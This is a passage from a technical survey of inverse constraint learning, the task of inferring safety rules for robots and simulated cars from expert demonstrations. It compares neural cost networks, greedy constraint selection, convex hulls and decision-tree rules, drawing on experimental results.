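| One network, all ten tasks | Roughly recovers the maze |

The first result occurs because an expert walking to one goal leaves most of the maze unvisited, while the learner explores widely. The network therefore learns to forbid corridors that the expert did not need. The other experts' demonstrations would show that these corridors are safe.

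Combining the networks afterwards probably fails for a related reason. If nine experts never use a corridor and one does, nine networks may give it a high cost. Taking the highest cost forbids the corridor, and taking the average is likely to forbid it too. When one network is trained on all the runs together, its training data include direct evidence that someone used the corridor safely. Kim and colleagues did not report a third way to combine the networks, taking the lowest cost, which allows a place if any network allows it. This would keep open every corridor that some network had learned was safe, but it might also allow movement through real walls where one network was wrong.

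The experiment is good evidence for training on all the demonstrations together, but much weaker evidence about whether to learn one constraint or several. Each of the ten networks was trained to represent the whole maze from a tenth of the data, so they were ten poor estimates of the same constraint rather than ten different rules. The experiment also didn't test a set of small, readable rules, such as one rectangle for each stretch of wall, trained on the combined demonstrations. The speed and boundary experiments suggest that the same loop can learn readable rules when the designer knows their form.

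Joint training also depends on tasks that cover the space well. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this by choosing start and goal points so that the next demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraint. It represents the constraint with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

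### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even perfect demonstrations may not reveal the rule the expert had in mind. Suppose the rule is that a car must not hit a tree. A car speeding toward the tree from two metres away has not yet broken the rule, but nothing the driver does can prevent the crash. A safe driver never gets into that state, so a learner will forbid it as well as the crash.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *failure set*, the states where the agent has already failed, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which failure is inevitable. They first prove that the best policies are the same whether the agent must avoid the failure set or the tube. A policy that never fails never enters a state from which failure is inevitable, and a policy that stays out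 of the tube also stays out of the failure set. Demonstrations from a safe expert therefore cannot show which of the two the expert was avoiding.

They then prove that an idealised version of the loop recovers the tube. In this version, the learner starts without constraints and visits every state with some probability, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. A perfect classifier's score depends on the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, which is infinite inside the tube and nowhere else. In practice an expert will not visit every safe state, so the learned set can be larger than the tube.

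The size of the tube depends on how well the agent can steer and stop. Qadri and colleagues ran the algorithm of Kim and colleagues on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as much as the other. The learned set was close to the obstacle for the more agile car and noticeably larger for the less agile one. In both cases, it resembled the tube that a standard numerical method computed from the known obstacle. Earlier experiments mostly used agile robots, which may be why researchers took the learned set to be the failure set.

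This affects whether a constraint learned on one machine can be used on another. A constraint learned from a sluggish car makes an agile car too cautious, because it forbids states from which the agile car could still escape. A constraint learned from an agile car can work for a sluggish one, provided that the sluggish car learns a policy for whole runs under the constraint and so learns to brake early. If the constraint were checked only against the car's next position, the car would brake too late.

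Learning the tube can help the machine that gave the demonstrations, since the agent gets a warning while it can still act and has fewer policies to search. To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all of the learned constraints forbid, but they have not tested this. The method would use several networks, but each would be a separate estimate of the same rule.

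### From a learned constraint to a safety filter

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the tube to build a safety filter. A filter sits between a controller that ignores safety and the machine, and changes the controller's commands only when necessary. Theirs relies on a *control barrier function*, a function B that is positive or zero in a safe region. For every state x where B applies, there must be some command u that satisfies

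$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the region, where B is zero, this means that B must not fall, so the machine stays inside. The filter picks the command closest to the original that meets the condition.

Designing B normally requires someone to specify the failure set. Yang and Sibai instead use the loop to learn a constraint network, which labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and then train a second network to serve as B. The tube suits this purpose because the states outside it are exactly those from which the machine can stay safe. Yang and Sibai also replace the computationally intensive training of a policy in each round with the filter, or with a search over a grid of commands, but their method requires knowing the machine's equations of motion.

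They compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true safety labels:

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels work about as well as the true ones on the pendulum and nearly as well on the car. On the quadrotor, a small flying machine with six state variables, they lead to more than ten times as many collisions as the true labels. Part of this gap comes from the grid search, since the collision rate fell to 9.3% without it. Two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations had collision rates of 65.7% and 75% on the quadrotor.

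The barrier function also loses its formal guarantee when a network only approximates the condition above. And someone has to choose the score at which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the task, and found that a poor choice could seriously harm performance.

### How safe the learned policies are

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four neural methods on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. With the method of Anwar and colleagues, the robots broke the hidden rule in 0% (Ant) to 88% (a swimming robot) of runs. A new method did somewhat better, with rates from 0% to 59%. It learns a probability distribution over constraints and requires the policy to satisfy every constraint sampled from that distribution, which makes the policy more cautious. No method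 was best on every task. A GAIL-based method had the lowest violation rates on the highway, 14% for speed and 19% for distance, but also by far the lowest rewards there.

These tests each had one rule, but the benchmark also included a highway task with two: a speed limit of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres. Each method again learned a single function for both rules. Violation rates stayed about the same as in the single-rule tasks, but rewards fell considerably. Some loss is natural, since two rules leave fewer ways to drive fast. Liu and colleagues did not train two separate functions on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from using only one.

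The more recent *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* questions whether a learner should score whole runs, because multiplying the scores of all the steps is very strict. One unfamiliar step can give a whole run a low score, and even a thousand steps that each score 0.99 give a product of about 0.00004. The paper's algorithm, SafeQIL, uses a network to estimate how likely each state is to appear in the demonstrations. It then uses this estimate to adjust the *Q-value* of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL subtracts a penalty and discourages Q-values above that of the most similar demonstrated state. The agent therefore still has a reason to return to familiar states after a risky step.

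The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average cost of each policy, with the reward in brackets. The variational method is the benchmark method that learns a distribution over constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational method | Agent that ignores safety | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
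| Circle within bounds | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety, but the humans had no violations. On the last two tasks, both learned policies also earned negative rewards, unlike the humans. The results for pressing buttons are very uncertain because SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73 over three training runs. In these tasks, 40 demonstrations were not enough for any of the methods to match the humans in both safety and performance.

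When Liu and colleagues added runs that broke the rules to the demonstrations, violation rates rose for all four methods. The method of Anwar and colleagues held up best, but it too got much worse when 80% of the runs contained violations.

### The case for a single network

The best argument for a single network is that demonstrations rarely show which rule the expert was following. A driver may avoid a lane because of a speed limit, a parked lorry or a patch of ice. A learner with several cost functions has to attribute the avoidance to one of them, and the recordings may not show which is right. A single function avoids this problem because it only has to represent that the lane is forbidden. If the rules are hard constraints, combining them loses no information about which behaviour is allowed, and every demonstration helps to train the same function.

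A network can also learn rules that nobody knows how to write down. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over, and Yang and Sibai mention tailgating. A designer who learns thresholds or rectangles instead has to choose measurements that can express such a rule, and more data cannot make up for a wrong choice. Training a single network is also simpler because there is only one budget and one weight λ to adjust. Kim and colleagues' main guarantee is about the policy's behavior, so it does not require the network to find the true rules or to separate them.

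This case is strongest when the rules are hard, the demonstrations are varied and the constraint will stay on the same kind of machine, and weaker when the constraint must transfer to a different one. The network that was transferred from Ant to a point robot worked after its designers had reduced its inputs to position. With so few inputs, a readable constraint, such as a threshold or a decision tree, might have worked as well. None of these experiments compared a single network with a set of separate constraints trained on the same demonstrations and inputs, so they don't show how much the network's flexibility helps.

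## Adding constraints one at a time or as flat boundaries

An engineer can build a list of constraints, instead of one network, in two main ways. The first starts with no constraints and adds simple ones, such as "never enter this cell", until they account for what the expert avoided. The second draws flat boundaries around everything the demonstrators did.

### Greedy selection

Scobee and Sastry take the first approach. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature. They use the same maximum-entropy model of the expert as Anwar and colleagues did later. Under a set C of constraints, a run ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

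$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \xi \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ obeys } C} e^{R(\xi)}.$$

The numerator depends only on the run and the known reward, so a new constraint can change a demonstration's probability only by forbidding something the demonstrator did, which drops it to zero, or by removing terms from the denominator Z(C), which raises it. A constraint that forbids something no demonstrator did therefore raises the probability of every demonstration.

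The rise is larger when the constraint removes more probable behaviour. Let p be the probability, under the current model, that a run passes through a certain cell. Forbidding the cell multiplies Z(C) by 1 − p, and so multiplies each demonstration's probability by 1/(1 − p). The best constraint to add is therefore the one that forbids the cell with the largest p among the cells that no demonstration passes through.

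Suppose a courier can take five routes, and every recorded courier takes the high street. The table shows how the model's predictions change as the algorithm adds constraints.

| Route | No constraints | Park forbidden | Park and bridge forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Park and bridge | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Bridge | 12% | 30% | 0% |
| High street | 26% | 65% | 93% |
| Harbour | 2% | 5% | 7% |

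At the start, 60% of the predicted runs cross the park, 32% cross the bridge and 2% pass the harbour, so the algorithm forbids the park. Of the remaining runs, 30% cross the bridge, so it forbids the bridge next and would forbid the harbour third.

Choosing constraints one at a time avoids the computationally hard problem of finding the best set of a given size. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i choices, this method has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%, but the bound does not show whether the chosen constraints are real.

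### When to stop adding constraints

If the algorithm never stopped adding constraints, it would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes the usual aim of the field as finding the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Keeping the set small conflicts with maximising the likelihood, so someone has to decide how much extra likelihood justifies another constraint.

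Scobee and Sastry make this decision with a threshold. They use the *KL divergence* to measure how far the model's predictions are from the recorded runs, and stop when the next constraint would reduce it by too little. In their model, the reduction equals −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. In the courier example, the reduction is 0.92 for the park, 0.36 for the bridge and 0.07 for the harbour. Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1, so a constraint must remove at least 9.5% of the remaining probability. The algorithm would therefore forbid the park and the bridge but not the harbour.

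They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but that is also a weakness. Suppose the park is off limits and the bridge is open. A courier would then skip the bridge on 70% of trips, so a single recording of a trip that skips it is very poor evidence of a rule against it. Ten such recordings are much better evidence, because the probability of skipping an open bridge ten times in a row is only 3%. Yet the gain from forbidding the bridge is 0.36 in both cases, and the algorithm forbids it in both. Extra demonstrations help only if one of them uses the bridge.

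The same problem appeared in simulations on a nine-by-nine grid. The share of false constraints fell as Scobee and Sastry added demonstrations and rose as they lowered the threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false.

With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm identified constraints of all three kinds on this grid, but it missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were going from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one, so they would almost never have made that move anyway. Missing the rule does no harm on this task, but it could on a task with a goal in the top-left corner.

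Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into cells one foot square, and first learned the reward by applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every cell of the obstacle, but the cells it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but could also have marked more cells outside it.

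The method assumes that no demonstration breaks a rule. If one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the algorithm could not have marked that cell as forbidden, even if the other 15 had avoided it.

It also assumes that actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to agents that sometimes slip. Its constraints limit the probability of stepping into a dangerous state, and the algorithm can set each limit as low as the demonstrations allow, which gives an estimate of how much risk the expert accepts. In the test, 100 simulated agents moved on a grid with a 10% chance of slipping at each step. The gains were large at first and dropped off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still a true constraint, but the sixth was false. It lay just outside the area the agents had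 visited, while the algorithm missed true constraints further away. A drop in the gain is a useful warning, but it does not mark exactly where the true constraints end.

### Experts with different preferences

Greedy selection needs to know the reward, which is difficult when experts want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method, MOCI, that learns preferences and constraints together. It assumes that there are K types of expert, each with its own weights on features such as terrain, and that all of them obey the same hard constraints. Nobody tells the algorithm which expert produced which run. It repeats three steps:

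1. Estimate how likely each run is to have come from each type of expert.
2. Adjust each type's weights so that the model's average features match those of its runs.
3. Add unvisited states to the shared list of constraints, one at a time, until the gain in likelihood falls below a threshold.

The main test used a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks, water and plain tiles. Ten simulated runs came from an expert that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, and both had to avoid the water. The researchers shuffled the 20 runs and removed the expert labels. MOCI recovered each expert's main preference and marked the water tiles as forbidden. It also marked several safe tiles that neither expert had visited as forbidden.

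Having two types of expert reduces such mistakes only because together they visit more tiles. Forbidding an unvisited tile never makes the runs of either type less likely, so the two types cannot "disagree" about it. Avoiding the remaining mistakes depends on the threshold, and the researchers call setting it arguably the most critical step. The algorithm misses real walls if the threshold is too high, and treats tiles that the experts merely disliked as walls if it is too low.

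The researchers also compared MOCI on a five-by-five grid with two earlier methods, the greedy method of McPherson and colleagues and the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. The mean squared error of the learned constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for the greedy method and 0.36 for the neural one. If each tile counts as either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 is less than one wrong tile out of 25, and 0.25 is about six. MOCI took a little over twice as long as the greedy method but ran about 13 times as fast as the neural one.

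This is weak evidence that a list of forbidden states can be more accurate than a single network. Neural networks are meant for problems much larger than 25 tiles, and both earlier methods assume a known reward and only one type of expert.

Separating the types of expert explains little of MOCI's advantage. When the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with only one type allowed, the average error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. That difference is small given the standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. Most of the advantage probably comes from learning a reward instead of using a given one. With two types, on average, 87% of the tiles MOCI marked as forbidden were truly forbidden, and it found 95% of all the truly forbidden tiles.

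### Adding flat boundaries

A constraint on one cell gives no information about the cell next to it, so a long wall needs many constraints and many demonstrations. A single linear inequality can describe the whole wall. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) adds such inequalities one at a time.

Papadimitriou and Li's method uses the fact that an optimal path often runs along a constraint boundary, where the expert could do better by crossing it. The *KKT conditions*, a standard set of equations for the best solution under constraints, require the push of the constraints to cancel the pull of the objective, and only constraints that the path touches can push. The method searches for the boundary that comes closest to balancing the recorded paths, then adds others one at a time until a new boundary barely improves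 the balance.

In a two-dimensional simulation with two walls, Papadimitriou and Li's method recovered most of the safe region from ten demonstrations. An earlier method by Chou and colleagues (2020) marked only rectangles around the recorded paths as safe, so it missed most of the safe ground further away. The two methods wrongly marked similar amounts of unsafe ground as safe. On a simulated robot arm, Papadimitriou and Li's method estimated two walls well from a single path.

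However, the walls in these tests were flat, as the method assumes, and the experts' paths to their goals touched the walls. If a path never touches a wall, the balance contains no information about that wall. The method also requires a known objective and linear equations of motion.

### The convex safe set

Lindner and colleagues need neither the reward nor the equations of motion. They assume only that the demonstrators are safe and that each true cost function is a weighted sum of known features. Their method first summarises each demonstrator's policy π by its expected feature totals,

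$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where **f**(s, a) lists the features of a state and action. With d features, each demonstrator becomes a point in d-dimensional space. The method then computes the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Each facet of the hull is an inequality a · **f**(π) ≤ b, which is a constraint with cost function a · **f**(s, a) and budget b. An agent can then train on any new reward under these constraints.

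Every policy whose totals lie inside the hull is safe, because its totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals, and a mixture of safe policies is safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee. Whatever the demonstrations, the true constraints could be exactly the facets of the hull, and then everything outside it would be unsafe.

A small example shows what the facets look like. Suppose drivers may speed at most 20% of the time and follow too closely at most 10% of the time. One recorded driver never does either, another speeds 20% of the time, and a third follows too closely 10% of the time. The hull is a triangle, and its slanted side says that

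$$\frac{\text{share of time speeding}}{20\%} + \frac{\text{share of time too close}}{10\%} \le 1.$$

The slanted side of the triangle does not match any real rule. It forbids a driver who speeds 15% of the time and follows too closely 8% of the time, although that driver respects both real limits. If a fourth driver reaches both limits at once, the triangle becomes a rectangle, and the two real limits replace the slanted side.

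The first driver's recording also matters because, without it, the other three points would form a triangle that excludes perfect driving. The method does not assume that less speeding is safer, so it can forbid a car from driving more carefully than the people the method learned from.

The hull approaches the true safe region if the demonstrators pursue varied goals well. When rewards are also weighted sums of the features, a driver who earns as much reward as the rules permit generally has feature totals at a corner of the true region. Lindner and colleagues prove that, if new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, the expected loss from staying inside the hull shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. In practice, the feature totals are estimated from a limited number of recordings, so the safety guarantee is approximate. An alternative construction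 accounts for this uncertainty to keep the policy safe with high probability, but its safe set can be empty if the estimates are poor.

The method becomes harder to use as features are added. With n true constraints and d features, the number of corners that demonstrations may have to cover is typically on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. In simple tests, Lindner and colleagues needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

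The number of facets can grow just as quickly. A theorem that McMullen proved in 1970 gives the maximum for any number of points. For 200 demonstrations it works out as follows:

| Features | Most facets possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 396 |
| 4 | 19,700 |
| 6 | 1,274,000 |

Real hulls usually have far fewer facets, because many demonstrations lie inside the hull or close to one another. Lindner and colleagues reduce the number further by building the hull one demonstration at a time, always adding the one furthest from the current hull, and stopping when the rest are close enough. This keeps the safety guarantee, since a hull of fewer safe points is still safe. However, even a few hundred facets would be a poor summary of four traffic rules.

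### Whether the hull only replays past behaviour

Kim and colleagues call this approach elegant but object that it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They argue that the learner can only replay mixtures of what the experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task.

Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments partly support this. They compared the hull with a simple baseline that stores every demonstrated policy and picks the best one for the new reward. The two performed identically, even after the researchers moved the goals. Theory predicts this, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstrated policy.

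When the environment changed, the replayed policies broke the limits, but an agent that planned afresh under the learned constraints stayed safe. The constraints were learned on a grid where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, then tested on one where it never did. They apply to feature totals, so they remain valid when the same actions have different results.

The strongest reply to the objection comes from the driving simulator, where the demonstrators only turned left or right at a junction and the test rewarded going straight on. Replaying old policies did poorly. With about 200 demonstrations, the learned constraints produced safe policies that earned high rewards. Unlike the replayed policies, these also stayed safe when the researchers replaced defensive surrounding drivers with aggressive ones.

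"Safe" here means within the budgets that the researchers set. The car could speed or follow too closely in up to 20% of steps, leave the road in up to 10% and be in a collision in up to 5%. The search for a policy also sometimes failed, especially when the hull was small. In those cases the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward, so some of the method's safety record comes from the car not crossing the junction at all.

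The car could go straight because the researchers built the hull from only four of the simulator's nine features: speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. A car going straight can have the same totals for these four as a car turning left. The researchers left out the feature that recorded whether a car had reached its goal by going straight. Every demonstrator would have scored zero on it, so including it would have made the hull forbid the new task. The researchers acknowledge that using all nine features would require more demonstrations and more varied ones.

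The objection is therefore correct about feature totals but not necessarily about behaviour, because an agent can do something new without changing its feature totals. In this experiment, the four features also matched the four true rules exactly, so the designers had already decided what the rules were about, and the method only had to learn how much of each feature to allow.

Kim and colleagues also depend on prior knowledge, but they encode it in the set of candidate cost functions. Their guarantee fails if the true constraint is not among the candidates, and Lindner and colleagues' guarantee fails if a rule depends on something the features leave out. The hull is the better choice when the rewards are unknown and the relevant quantities are few and obvious. It is of little use if the designer knows the rewards but cannot name the quantities.

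### Different constraints for different experts

The constraint sets described so far apply to every agent, but in some data, different agents follow different rules. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues give the example of trucks and cars, which should keep different distances from the vehicle ahead.

Pooling such data can be dangerous. Suppose trucks must stay at least 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead and cars at least 20. If the data include a car at 25 metres, a greedy learner can no longer forbid that distance for any vehicle, and a convex hull built from both kinds of vehicle would let a truck follow as closely as a car. Applying both rules to every vehicle would be safe, but cars would also have to stay 40 metres behind.

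Qiao and colleagues instead learn a separate neural constraint for each type of agent, without knowing which agent produced each recorded run. Their algorithm sorts the runs by type, learns a constraint for each type, trains a policy under each constraint, and repeats. It sorts whole runs because a truck and a car may behave identically at any one moment. Each type's policy has its own occupancy measure, so the states and actions over a whole run are better evidence of which type produced it.

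The test used two types of simulated robot. One type had to stay out of an area on one side, and the other had to stay out of an area on the opposite side. The table gives the share of runs in which each type broke its rule, first when the learner had one constraint for all the data and then when it had one per type.

| Robot | One shared constraint (type 1 / type 2) | One constraint per type (type 1 / type 2) |
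|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Separate constraints helped on every robot, though violations remained common on two of them. The algorithm also recovered after the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the runs in the first round. In a preliminary test based on real highway recordings, it had to distinguish between two groups of cars, one that kept at least 20 metres from the car ahead and one that kept at least 40. The policies it learned for the first group always kept the gap above 20 metres, and those for the second mostly kept it above 40.

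MOCI and Qiao and colleagues' method could explain the same recordings in opposite ways. MOCI assumes that experts share constraints but differ in their preferences, while Qiao and colleagues assume a known reward and attribute the differences to constraints. A driver who always stays 40 metres behind the car ahead may be obeying a stricter rule or may just be cautious. A rule must hold in every later task, whereas a driver in a hurry may give up a preference. Neither method tests the other's explanation, so an engineer has to know which one applies before choosing between them.

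## Constraints written as readable rules

A set of forbidden cells or facets can be accurate but hard to read, because one ordinary rule may take dozens of entries to express. Some methods instead learn rules roughly as people write them, using thresholds on named measurements joined by "and" and "or" and sometimes by "always" or "until".

### From recordings to boxes

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens first enclose the experts' behaviour in boxes. They then write a formula that forbids everything outside the boxes, train an agent to obey it, and delete the parts of the formula that seem unnecessary.

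An ordinary decision tree learns to separate two groups, such as safe and unsafe steps, but safe demonstrations contain only one group. *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation* (Itani, Lecron and Fortemps, 2018) presents a tree for such data, which looks for ranges where the data are dense. Baert and colleagues apply this tree to the experts' recordings, treating each step as a separate data point described by features such as speed.

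For each feature, the algorithm estimates how densely the recorded values x₁, …, xₙ cluster around any value z:

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{z-x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here K is a bell curve and h sets its width. The formula places a small bell curve on every recorded value and adds them up, so the total is high where values cluster. The algorithm then turns this curve into intervals:

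1. Keep the parts of the range where the density is above a small fraction of its peak, such as 5%.
2. Split an interval if the density dips far enough between two peaks, for example to half the height of the lower one.
3. Drop any interval that holds very few data points, such as less than 2% of them.
4. Shrink each remaining interval until it just covers the recorded values inside it.

To choose which feature to split on, the algorithm compares the data points with an equal number of imaginary outliers spread evenly over each feature's current range. If interval i holds nᵢ data points and n′ᵢ imaginary outliers, the feature's score is the sum of nᵢn′ᵢ/(nᵢ + n′ᵢ) over all intervals, and lower scores are better. With 100 data points, a feature whose values all fall within a fifth of its range scores 16.7, while one whose values fall within half of its range scores 33.3, so the algorithm picks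 the first. It then repeats the procedure inside each interval, using only the data points there. Each path down the finished tree describes a box, with a range for every feature used along the way.

Ignoring sparse data makes the method tolerant of mistakes. A few bad steps in the recordings need not affect the boxes, whereas a single bad step stops Scobee and Sastry's greedy method from marking a cell as forbidden. But ignoring sparse data can also exclude safe behaviour that is rare. Suppose cars in the recordings mostly drive at about 30 or 100 km/h and spend little time accelerating. The tree may then keep two speed ranges and forbid the speeds between them, although every driver passed through those speeds.

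### From boxes to a formula

Baert and colleagues illustrate the next step with an agent that crosses a square from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9). A forbidden rectangle blocks the direct route, so the experts go along the bottom and then up the right side. The tree encloses their paths in two boxes. In one, x is between 0.1 and 0.7 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. In the other, x is between 0.7 and 0.9 and y is between 0.1 and 0.9.

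The constraint is everything outside these boxes. Written as a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, it has six clauses joined by "or", and the conditions within each clause are joined by "and". A step breaks the constraint if any clause is true.

| Clause | After pruning |
|---|---|
| x < 0.1 | deleted |
| x > 0.9 | deleted |
| 0.1 < x < 0.7 and y < 0.1 | deleted |
| 0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3 | kept |
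| 0.7 < x < 0.9 and y < 0.1 | deleted |
| 0.7 < x < 0.9 and y > 0.9 | deleted |

Baert and colleagues decide which clauses to delete by training an agent that incurs a cost of 1 whenever any clause is true. They count how often the agent checks and violates each clause, and delete clauses whose violation rate is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. An agent that seeks reward will often violate the fourth clause, because the direct route goes through the region it covers. The experts gave up reward to stay out of that region, so the clause probably reflects a real rule. The other five clauses cover places that neither the experts nor the agent had a reason to visit.

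Pruning applies the reasoning that Scobee and Sastry use to add constraints, but in reverse. Like their method, it loses true rules that do not matter for the current task. It requires a known reward and an environment to train in, while building the tree requires neither.

The six clauses can be read separately, but they form a single cost function for the agent. If the budget is zero, combining them does not change which behaviour the rules allow.

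### The missing guarantee

A union of boxes is generally not convex. Baert and colleagues describe it as convex on the grounds that each box is convex and that unions preserve convexity, but it is intersections that preserve convexity. The two boxes in the example form an L. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) both lie inside it, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), violates the one clause that survives pruning.

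The mistake matters because Baert and colleagues rely on convexity to apply the safety guarantee of Lindner and colleagues. That guarantee concerns expected feature totals over whole runs, but the tree's boxes contain the features of single steps, so it would not apply even if the boxes formed a convex set.

A convex set would also be the wrong shape here, because the smallest one containing the experts' paths includes (0.5, 0.5), which the experts deliberately avoided. The boxes describe the safe ground better, but they aren't guaranteed to contain only safe ground. If some experts pass a puddle on the left and others on the right, and the tree doesn't split the data between them, one box will cover the puddle. A box can also include combinations of feature values that no expert demonstrated.

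A much narrower guarantee holds if every true rule is a threshold on one feature and applies at every step. The safe region is then a box, so a box that fits tightly around safe data points cannot extend beyond it. Pruning removes even this guarantee, because deleting a clause allows the agent to do more.

### How well the rules transfer

Baert and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, Point and Car. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, and Car has two separately driven wheels. Each robot had to avoid hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box to it. The tree used 20 features: acceleration and velocity in two directions, and 16 sensor readings of how close hazards were on each side. The experts were agents trained with the true constraints.

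The agents that obeyed the learned rules roughly matched the experts in reward and in true cost. An earlier neural method from the same group, given demonstrations from the same experts, failed to produce a satisfactory policy. This is one of the few direct comparisons between readable rules and a single neural cost function, but it is weak evidence for rules. Baert and colleagues compared against only one neural method, in environments far more complex than those in which the group had first tested it, and they picked the tree depth that worked best in each environment.

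The rules worked less well in new settings. The table compares agents using rules learned from a different robot or task with agents using rules learned from the same robot and task.

| Rules learned from | Used for | Reward | True cost | Reward with own rules | True cost with own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, pushing | Point, goal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point, goal | Point, pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
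| Car, goal | Point, goal | 12.2 | 41.0 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point, goal | Car, goal | 4.9 | 35.1 | 15.1 | 33.7 |

Rules from the pushing task made the Point robot much safer on the goal task but cut its reward by 96%. Rules from the goal task doubled the cost on the pushing task without raising the reward. The Car robot showed the same pattern. Moving rules between robots on the same task usually worked better, although the Car robot lost two thirds of its reward when it used the Point robot's rules.

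The hazards were equally forbidden in both tasks, so a formula that captured only the true rule should have transferred well. The learned formulas also described how the experts happened to move. For example, the pruned formula for the Point robot's goal task limits speed and acceleration as well as closeness to hazards. The pushing task was so hard that even agents trained with the true constraints earned little reward, so the demonstrations from it were probably a poor sample of safe behaviour.

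Tree depth has a similar effect. Deeper trees split the data into smaller boxes, so their formulas forbid more. On the pushing task, greater depth brought agents closer to the experts' paths and tended to lower their cost, but it also made the formula more likely to forbid safe behaviour. An engineer who doesn't know the true rules can't measure the true cost, so the right depth is hard to choose.

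### A formula for the motorway

The most realistic test used recordings of traffic on German motorways. The ten features were the car's speed along and across the road, its distances to the cars ahead and behind in three lanes, and its distances to the two edges of the road. The agent that obeyed the learned formula left the road less often and had fewer collisions than two agents without constraints, one of which had hand-designed penalties for leaving the road and for colliding. The constrained agent also earned the most reward. Nobody knows the true rules behind the recordings, so Baert and colleagues could not measure how often the agent broke them.

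Even after pruning, the formula was long. It began with eight simple limits, including these:

- a speed between 20.67 and 47.47 metres per second (about 74 to 171 km/h)
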